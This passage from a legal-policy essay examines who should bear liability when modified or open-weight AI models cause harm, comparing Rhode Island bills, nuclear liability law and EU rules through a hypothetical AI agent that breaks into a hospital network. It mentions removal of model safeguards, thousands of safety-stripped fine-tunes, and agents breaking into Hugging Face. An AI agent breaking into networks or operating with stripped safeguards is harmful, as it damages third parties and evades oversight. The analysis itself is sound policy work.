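The definitions had a second gap, probably from a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned version counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million, and as a covered model only if it cost more than $10 million. If B had spent $5 million, its version might have been neither, and no developer would have been strictly liable for the harm it caused. But the bill also mentioned a copy "combined with other software", which might still have allowed a claim over C's agent.

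### The 2026 bill makes B a developer too

Carson introduced another bill in February 2026, H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). This version drops the thresholds and protects users as well as outsiders. It also replaces the test of anticipation, so that developers escape strict liability only if the user or a modifier intended the AI's conduct or caused it through negligence. If C knew of the danger but was careful, C's knowledge would no longer release A.

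However, the new definition of a developer includes anyone who trains an AI system "by fine-tuning an existing model", with no minimum, so B's $10,000 now puts it in the same category as A. If B and C were both careful, A and B are both strictly liable, and the bill does not rank them or divide the loss between them.

B also remains a modifier under the exception, so it is strictly liable only if it removed the safeguards with care. If it was careless, the hospital loses its strict liability claim against both B and the other developer, and would have to sue B for ordinary negligence instead.

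Another problem is that H 8052 defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a "covered model" or its derivative but, unlike the 2025 bill, does not define those terms. B could therefore argue that it never fine-tuned anything in the bill's sense.

The table compares the two bills, assuming that B and C each have $50 million, A can pay the whole loss, and a careless firm could reasonably have anticipated the break-in.

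| What happened | Hospital receives under H 5224 | Hospital receives under H 8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody downstream was careless or could have anticipated the break-in | $2 billion from A | $2 billion from A and B |
| C anticipated the danger but took reasonable care | Nothing, unless A or B was negligent | $2 billion from A and B |
| B carelessly removed the safeguards | $50 million from B, unless A or C was also negligent | $50 million from B, unless A or C was also negligent |

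The last row matters most for channeling. A does best when the modifier is careless and has little money, because A then owes nothing instead of $2 billion unless the hospital proves that A was negligent too. The hospital may even have to show that B and C were careful, because the strict liability claim depends on it. A nuclear operator, by contrast, stays liable to victims even if somebody else's mistake caused the accident.

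H 8052 also strengthens the defences, which applied only to strict liability in the 2025 version. They are now "absolute" and extend to liability under common law. Suppose A negligently skipped its tests and the model later gave a patient wrong advice that a competent human adviser might also have given. Although the bill was meant to add a remedy, it might protect A even from an ordinary negligence claim.

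### Objections in Rhode Island

TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, opposed both bills. Its regional director, Gilrein, objected in *HB 5224* (2025) that the first did not define a "user of the model" and would make developers pay for versions they had no part in building, whatever third parties did. The complaint about the definition is fair, because it is unclear whether the user is C, which built the agent, or a customer of C's who started it. But in the second complaint, Gilrein overlooks the exception for conduct that a user or modifier could have anticipated, which would have released developers quite often.

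TechNet's *HB 8052* (2026) described the exception accurately and focused on the definition of a developer. TechNet objected that a company that publishes a model for research could be strictly liable for a stranger's modification that the company did not know about and could not control. This objection is serious when A has given up control of the model, but weak when B fine-tunes it on A's own computers.

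TechNet also claimed that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety, because a developer is liable however careful it is. But care still reduces the number of accidents the developer has to pay for, which is why A was willing to spend $10 million a year on it in the earlier example.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition's *H.8052, An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) proposed a simpler principle, that whoever controls a step in an AI model's development should be responsible for that step. This sounds fair to the companies, but the hospital would again have to find out which step went wrong before it knew whom to sue.

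Neither bill got out of committee. FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) shows that the House committee held the first for further study on 11 February 2025, and BillTrack50 (2025) records the same outcome for Gu's bill in March. The House committee held H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no later progress.

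### What an AI hand-over lacks

A nuclear hand-over has a definite moment, a licensed recipient and an insurance check. AI modification has no equivalent of any of these.

There is no agreed moment when responsibility for a modified model passes to B. B might make fifty fine-tunes in a month, keep some, merge two and discard the others. Responsibility could pass when B obtains the model, when B first changes the weights, when the changes together make the model dangerous, or when B supplies a version to C. The directive and the compute thresholds are based on different events.

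The Spanish operator can transfer its spent fuel only to a licensed recipient, but A may supply its model to a firm that no authority has approved. Nobody checks whether that firm can pay damages. If a modification costing $10,000 were enough to move all liability from A to B, $2 billion of exposure would pass to a company with $50 million.

Developers could exploit such a rule by giving each small customer a tool that fine-tunes the model slightly before first use, which would make every customer the liable party. The Paris Convention guards against a similar trick by requiring a direct economic interest, but that wouldn't be enough for AI, because each customer has a real interest in its own version. The insurance requirement would have to prevent this.

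### Keeping A liable until an insured firm takes over

The simplest fix to the Rhode Island bills would be to stop B's carelessness from defeating the hospital's claim against A. A would pay the $2 billion and then recover what it could from B. Because B has only $50 million in assets, A would bear the remaining $1.95 billion, which is harsh if B caused most of the harm. But A chose to deal with B and could have asked for insurance, while the hospital could do neither.

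Keeping A liable also gives the incentive to test to the firm with enough to lose. Suppose that fully retesting B's version would cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the accident from 3 to 2 per cent. If A were liable, the test would save it $20 million a year in expected damages. If B were liable instead, the test would save it only $500,000, because B can lose at most $50 million, so neither firm would pay for the test.

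A law could still let B take over liability voluntarily. Before supplying its version, B would register it with a public authority, name the original model, and show an insurer's certificate for the required amount. A would stay liable until the authority accepted the registration. A digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if even one number changes, could identify exactly which version B had accepted liability for.

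Few small firms would use the registration procedure, because B, like C, could not afford the $60 million yearly premium. It would mostly suit large companies that retrain a model heavily and want to run it themselves. In practice, the developer would pay for harms from everyone else's modified models.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, prefers to divide the loss. He would trace the decisions that shaped an AI's behaviour, from the choice of training objective to the user's instructions, and base each party's share on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. If a modifier strips the safeguards from a model that it accesses through the developer's service, the developer's share falls and the shares of those downstream rise. The direction seems right, but the example is not the best case for reducing the developer's share, because the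 developer can retest a modified model that stays on its own computers.

To deal with the problem of proof, Hilbert suggests copying the American Superfund law on polluted land, under which each contributor must disprove its share. American courts have generally been stricter, and can make one polluter pay for the whole clean-up unless it proves that the harm is divisible.

Applied to AI, the stricter version would turn the difficulty that Wang and colleagues describe into an advantage for victims. If nobody can separate A's contribution from B's, A fails to meet its burden of proof and pays for everything. Nuclear law treats inseparable damage in much the same way.

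A could sometimes meet that burden by recreating the incident, which is possible with software but not with a wrecked reactor. It could rebuild the situation on test computers and run C's agent a thousand times with the original model and a thousand times with B's version. If the original attacked the hospital in 2 runs and B's version in 400, B's change clearly mattered. The result would not show that A's training was irrelevant, since B's version could break in only because A had trained a model able to do so. It would be better evidence for A's recourse claim against B than for rejecting the hospital's claim against A.

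Legislators could use the same comparison, made before any accident, in place of a compute threshold. B would become responsible if its version refused far fewer dangerous requests than the original. This rule would cover the $10,000 fine-tune but not the training on Icelandic property law. But Wang and colleagues warn that tests of general-purpose models poorly predict their behaviour in real use, partly because later adaptations change it greatly. B's version could pass every test and still attack a network once C had added passwords and a new control program. A test score would therefore work better as a warning to A than as the point where A's liability ends.

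If A hosts the model, it can act on that warning by refusing to run B's version, demanding more insurance or charging B for the added risk. But if B has downloaded the weights, A may not know that B exists.

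## Why open-weight release leaves no operator

A developer that hosts its model can refuse to run a dangerous modification, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it without the developer's permission.

Suppose A publishes its weights. B, who uses only a pseudonym, alters the model and posts the new version on a public website. C downloads B's version, builds its agent on it and runs the agent itself. The agent does the same $2 billion of damage to the hospital, and nobody can find out who B is.

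### The five conditions after release

Nuclear law can name one operator because that party is identifiable in advance, controls the hazard, can pay, is within the courts' reach and takes over at a clear moment. Open-weight release affects control first. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, choose who has access, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. If A learned that its model was attacking hospitals, it could publish a safer version the next day, but C could keep using the old one.

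C can monitor its own copy and switch it off, which makes C more like a reactor operator than A is. But thousands of people may be running copies, and no authority has a list of them. A very large model may need rented machines, and the company that rents them out will have customer records. Those records may not remain useful for identifying operators, though. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year or less.

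The hospital can identify A, which may be rich enough to pay. It can collect nothing from B, no matter how rich B is. It can collect from C only if it can find C, and only as much as C has.

There is also no hand-over, because A still has its weights after C downloads them, and nobody checks whether C has insurance or has agreed to take on any liability. A can be named in advance and perhaps made to pay, but C has control, so neither meets all five conditions.

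### How far open models trail closed ones

This matters more because open models are capable enough to do a lot of harm. AISI tested them on two kinds of hacking task and published the results in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

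AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded hospital.

Epoch AI reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on hacking. Epoch AI and AISI use different indexes, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gap grew after July. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on general ability from January to late May 2026.

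The lag could lengthen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model from Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Open models can still be dangerous while they lag. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

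If the lag is about six months, a law that channeled liability only for hosted models would provide a named operator for each hacking ability for about six months. After that, people could get a similar ability from a model with no operator.

Many of the strongest open models also come from developers outside the jurisdiction of American and European courts. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are all Chinese. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released eight months earlier, scores 140.8. That 10.8-point difference is larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models.

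If A were one of these Chinese companies, the hospital would have to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction, and then find the company's assets in the United States or ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Members of the nuclear treaties must enforce each other's judgments, but no AI treaty requires this. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the reverse example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A patient who received bad advice could probably sue the local company, but whether the American developer is liable is unsettled.

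### Making the releaser liable for good

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) pointed out a gap in the draft AI Act, which European governments were still negotiating. The draft would have made whoever released a model liable for foreseeable harm. But if a terrorist used an altered version, the liable party would be the unknown person who had altered and released it (B in the hospital case), not the original developer.

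They would instead make the original developer liable for catastrophic damage "regardless of who causes the damage". The developer would be liable whether it published the weights deliberately or by accident, an employee leaked them, or an outsider stole them. Developers would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties. Lawmakers could cap the liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does.

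A would then owe the hospital money even though B altered the model and C ran it. The amount depends on a threshold that Gopal and colleagues leave to lawmakers. They suggest setting it at a fraction of the harm from Covid-19, which could easily exclude a $2 billion loss. If the threshold were $500 million, a statute would have to specify whether A owes the full $2 billion or only the $1.5 billion above the threshold.

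They compare their rule with the liability of nuclear plant owners but call it less severe. A nuclear operator is liable whether or not anyone foresaw the accident, whereas this rule applies only to foreseeable catastrophes and requires evidence that the risk was known. A developer might therefore avoid testing for dangerous abilities to keep from creating such evidence. Compulsory insurance should counter this, because an insurer would charge more to cover a model that nobody had tested thoroughly.

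The proposal's rule for stolen weights closely matches nuclear law, which keeps an operator liable for stolen fuel until another operator takes it over. Both rules give whoever holds the weights or fuel a reason to guard them. Deliberate release has no close nuclear equivalent, because liability for fuel can pass only to another operator. The same principle would leave A liable for the weights it released, since nobody who downloads them has qualified as an operator.

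But the police may end the danger from a stolen cask by recovering it, whereas nobody can retrieve every copy of a model, so A's liability would have no natural end. At the 3 per cent yearly chance of an accident assumed earlier, a fair premium would be $60 million a year. At 5 per cent interest, those premiums would be worth about $260 million on the day of release if the model stayed dangerous for five years, and $1.2 billion if it stayed dangerous indefinitely.

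A might also go bankrupt while other people were still running its model, so lawmakers could require it to pay for several years of insurance before release. The insurer would not know how many copies people would run, but it could test what the model can do. Gopal and colleagues would base premiums on such tests, so a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would add nothing to the premium.

Holding A liable can still serve a purpose even though A cannot prevent the accident once the weights are public, because A decides whether to release them and that decision affects every later copy. Before release, A could test the model more thoroughly, publish a weaker version, or host the model for several months while hospitals fix the weaknesses the model finds. After release, thousands of users would each have to be careful, and some would not be. A is therefore probably the least-cost avoider,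 before release, of the combined risk from all the copies.

The larger weakness is that the rule would bind only developers within reach of the courts. If liability stopped A from releasing its model, C might download a similar one from Z.ai. The hospital would be in no less danger and would have no insured developer to sue.

### Suing whoever ran the copy

A law could instead make C the operator. C chose to rely on a stranger's version of the model, gave the agent its passwords, and was the only firm able to switch the copy off. Making C strictly liable would give it a reason to use a tested version. If C needed insurance, its insurer might refuse to cover an agent built on weights from an anonymous source.

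This works for a company that does business openly and buys the insurance. If C instead used a false name and its own computers, the hospital would probably recover nothing.

In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), responded to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open models. He opposed such a ban, partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). Bad actors are also unlikely to register as operators or buy insurance, so deployer liability would cover accidents by honest firms, which matter, but would leave out most deliberate attacks.

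### The site that hosts the weights

B's version reached C through a website, perhaps Hugging Face. The site is an attractive defendant because it is easy to identify. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the site will also have a very rich parent company. It has some power to prevent harm, since it can remove a model, ask uploaders to prove who they are and keep records of downloads.

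The hosting site cannot monitor or switch off a copy that C has already downloaded, and C may get the same file elsewhere. The site would also struggle to check everything it publishes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face for models with their safety constraints removed returns more than 8,000 results. If testing one version thoroughly cost $1 million, as in the earlier example, testing them all would cost more than $8 billion. A site strictly liable for every file would presumably remove most of them, including harmless ones.

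Under current American law, the hospital would struggle to sue such a site. The site publishes almost anyone's models on the same terms, so it looks much like the platforms that the Supreme Court declined to hold liable for aiding terrorists. It could also rely on Section 230, which, as The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* explains, generally protects websites from liability for information supplied by others. The hospital could answer that its loss came from what the agent did, not from anything the site published, and both arguments are plausible.

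A narrower duty makes more sense, such as requiring the site to remove a version after a specific, credible warning and to preserve its records of the uploader. If A or a security researcher had reported B's version before C downloaded it, the site could have prevented this accident for very little money. If no one had reported it, the site would not have to pay in B's place, but the hospital could still use the site's records to look for B.

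### Negligence for a careless release

Lawmakers could also let the hospital sue A for negligence, without channelling liability to a single operator. TechNet, the lobby group that opposed the Rhode Island bills, prefers a test of whether the developer acted reasonably. According to DT Next's editorial *Product liability*, ordinary American law generally holds companies liable if they knew or should have known about the danger of their products, but courts apply strict liability to some especially dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals or running a nuclear plant.

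The hospital would have a good case if A had skipped standard tests, or if A had published the model after tests showed it could break into hospital computer systems. Its case would be harder if A had done every customary test before releasing a capable model, because the hospital would then have to argue that releasing it at all was unreasonable.

Weil criticizes courts for asking narrow questions in negligence cases. Here, a court may ask whether A tested its model well enough, but not whether the benefits of release justified the risk. The second question matters most because A can take no further precautions after release.

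Causation would also be hard to prove. A could argue that B's changes caused the accident, or that C would have used another open model if A's had not existed. The second argument would be weak if A's model was six months ahead of every other open model, but much stronger if GLM-5.3 was just as good at hacking.

Negligence has one advantage over channeling, because the hospital can sue A, C and the hosting site and collect from whichever was careless. If A is solvent and is held jointly and severally liable, the hospital recovers the full $2 billion. If everyone was reasonably careful, or only B was careless, it recovers nothing.

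### The European exclusion for open-source software

Recital 13 of the EU's Product Liability Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But the directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that the exemption is meant to protect innovation and research, and describes its scope as debated.

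The exclusion does not cover software supplied commercially. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. Cyber Laws, a legal information site, adds that liability applies once someone builds the software into a commercial product. If the break-in injured patients, they could therefore sue C over its agent, even if the flaw came from A's free weights. If B was a hobbyist who published the altered version for free, the patients could not use the directive against B, even if they found B.

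A's position is less certain. A university that publishes weights for research would probably qualify for the exclusion, but a company that gives weights away to attract customers for its paid services might not. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 commercially on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so it would be hard to describe the release of the weights as separate from its business.

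Open-weight models are also not always open-source software. Epoch AI's table marks some models as open for restricted use only, including Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. If people may not freely use and change a model, its developer has a weaker claim to the exclusion, even though the developer has lost just as much control over the copies.

### Whether liability would end open release

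Opponents of liability for releasers say it would stop companies from publishing models. TechNet warned in Rhode Island that strict liability would "significantly chill" open release. A developer earns nothing directly from most copies of a free model but would have to insure all of them. Small developers might be unable to afford the insurance, and large ones could avoid most of the risk by hosting their models instead of releasing them. Businesses that now run open models themselves would then depend on a few hosting companies.

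They would lose several advantages of open models. AISI points out that people can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and keep using it after the developer has moved on. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model performed worse.

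Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Amodei did not sign, but he agrees that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

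These are good reasons to protect most open models, and liability that depends on dangerous abilities would exempt most of them. Amodei calls open models without such abilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed. His critics accuse Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of trying to hold back cheaper competitors. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run their own models need chips.

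The main objection to an exemption is that it rewards a developer for giving up control. If A hosted the model, it would be liable for failing to stop the agent. Publishing the same model would remove that liability because A could not stop the agent. According to McCabe, companies warn that open-source models make responsibility harder to assign. But a developer that chooses to release a model helps create that difficulty, so it is a poor reason to excuse the developer.

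Safety oversight already somewhat favours open-weight release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risk covers certain closed models but apparently not yet open ones.

### Hosting or release

Suppose A would earn $50 million a year by hosting its model, before paying damages. If it released the weights, it would earn $35 million a year by selling support and attracting customers to its other products. The yearly chance of the $2 billion accident is 1 per cent if A hosts the model, because of monitoring, and 3 per cent if A releases it. The expected damage is therefore $20 million a year with hosting and $60 million with release.

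The table shows A's yearly result after expected damages. In the last row, the hospital has a one-in-five chance of proving the release was negligent.

| Liability rule | If A hosts | If A releases | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability either way | $30 million | Loses $25 million | Host |
| Strict liability for hosting, none for release | $30 million | $35 million | Release |
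| Strict liability for hosting, negligence for release | $30 million | $23 million | Host |

With the exemption, A releases the model to gain an extra $5 million a year, and the expected damage rises by $40 million. The more dangerous the model is, the more the exemption is worth to A, because A avoids a larger bill. Even weak liability can change the decision. In this example, A would host the model if the hospital had more than a one in twelve chance of winning.

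The table leaves out what other people gain from free weights. Release is better overall if researchers, small businesses and other users gain over $55 million a year more from it than they would from hosting. Strict liability would still lead A to host the model instead of releasing it, because A would pay for all of the damage but receive only part of the benefit. This is the best argument against making releasers permanently liable.

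It does not justify an exemption, though. If the public benefits from a release, the government could pay part of A's insurance premium, and the hospital would still receive compensation. Under an exemption, the hospital would bear a $2 billion loss while everyone else benefited from a free model.

An exemption would also affect a developer that both hosts its model and publishes the weights. Suppose A does this, and sees from its monitoring that C's agent is probing other companies' networks. A closes C's account, but C downloads the weights and carries on. A has protected itself from liability, but the hospital is in more danger than before because nobody is monitoring the agent now.
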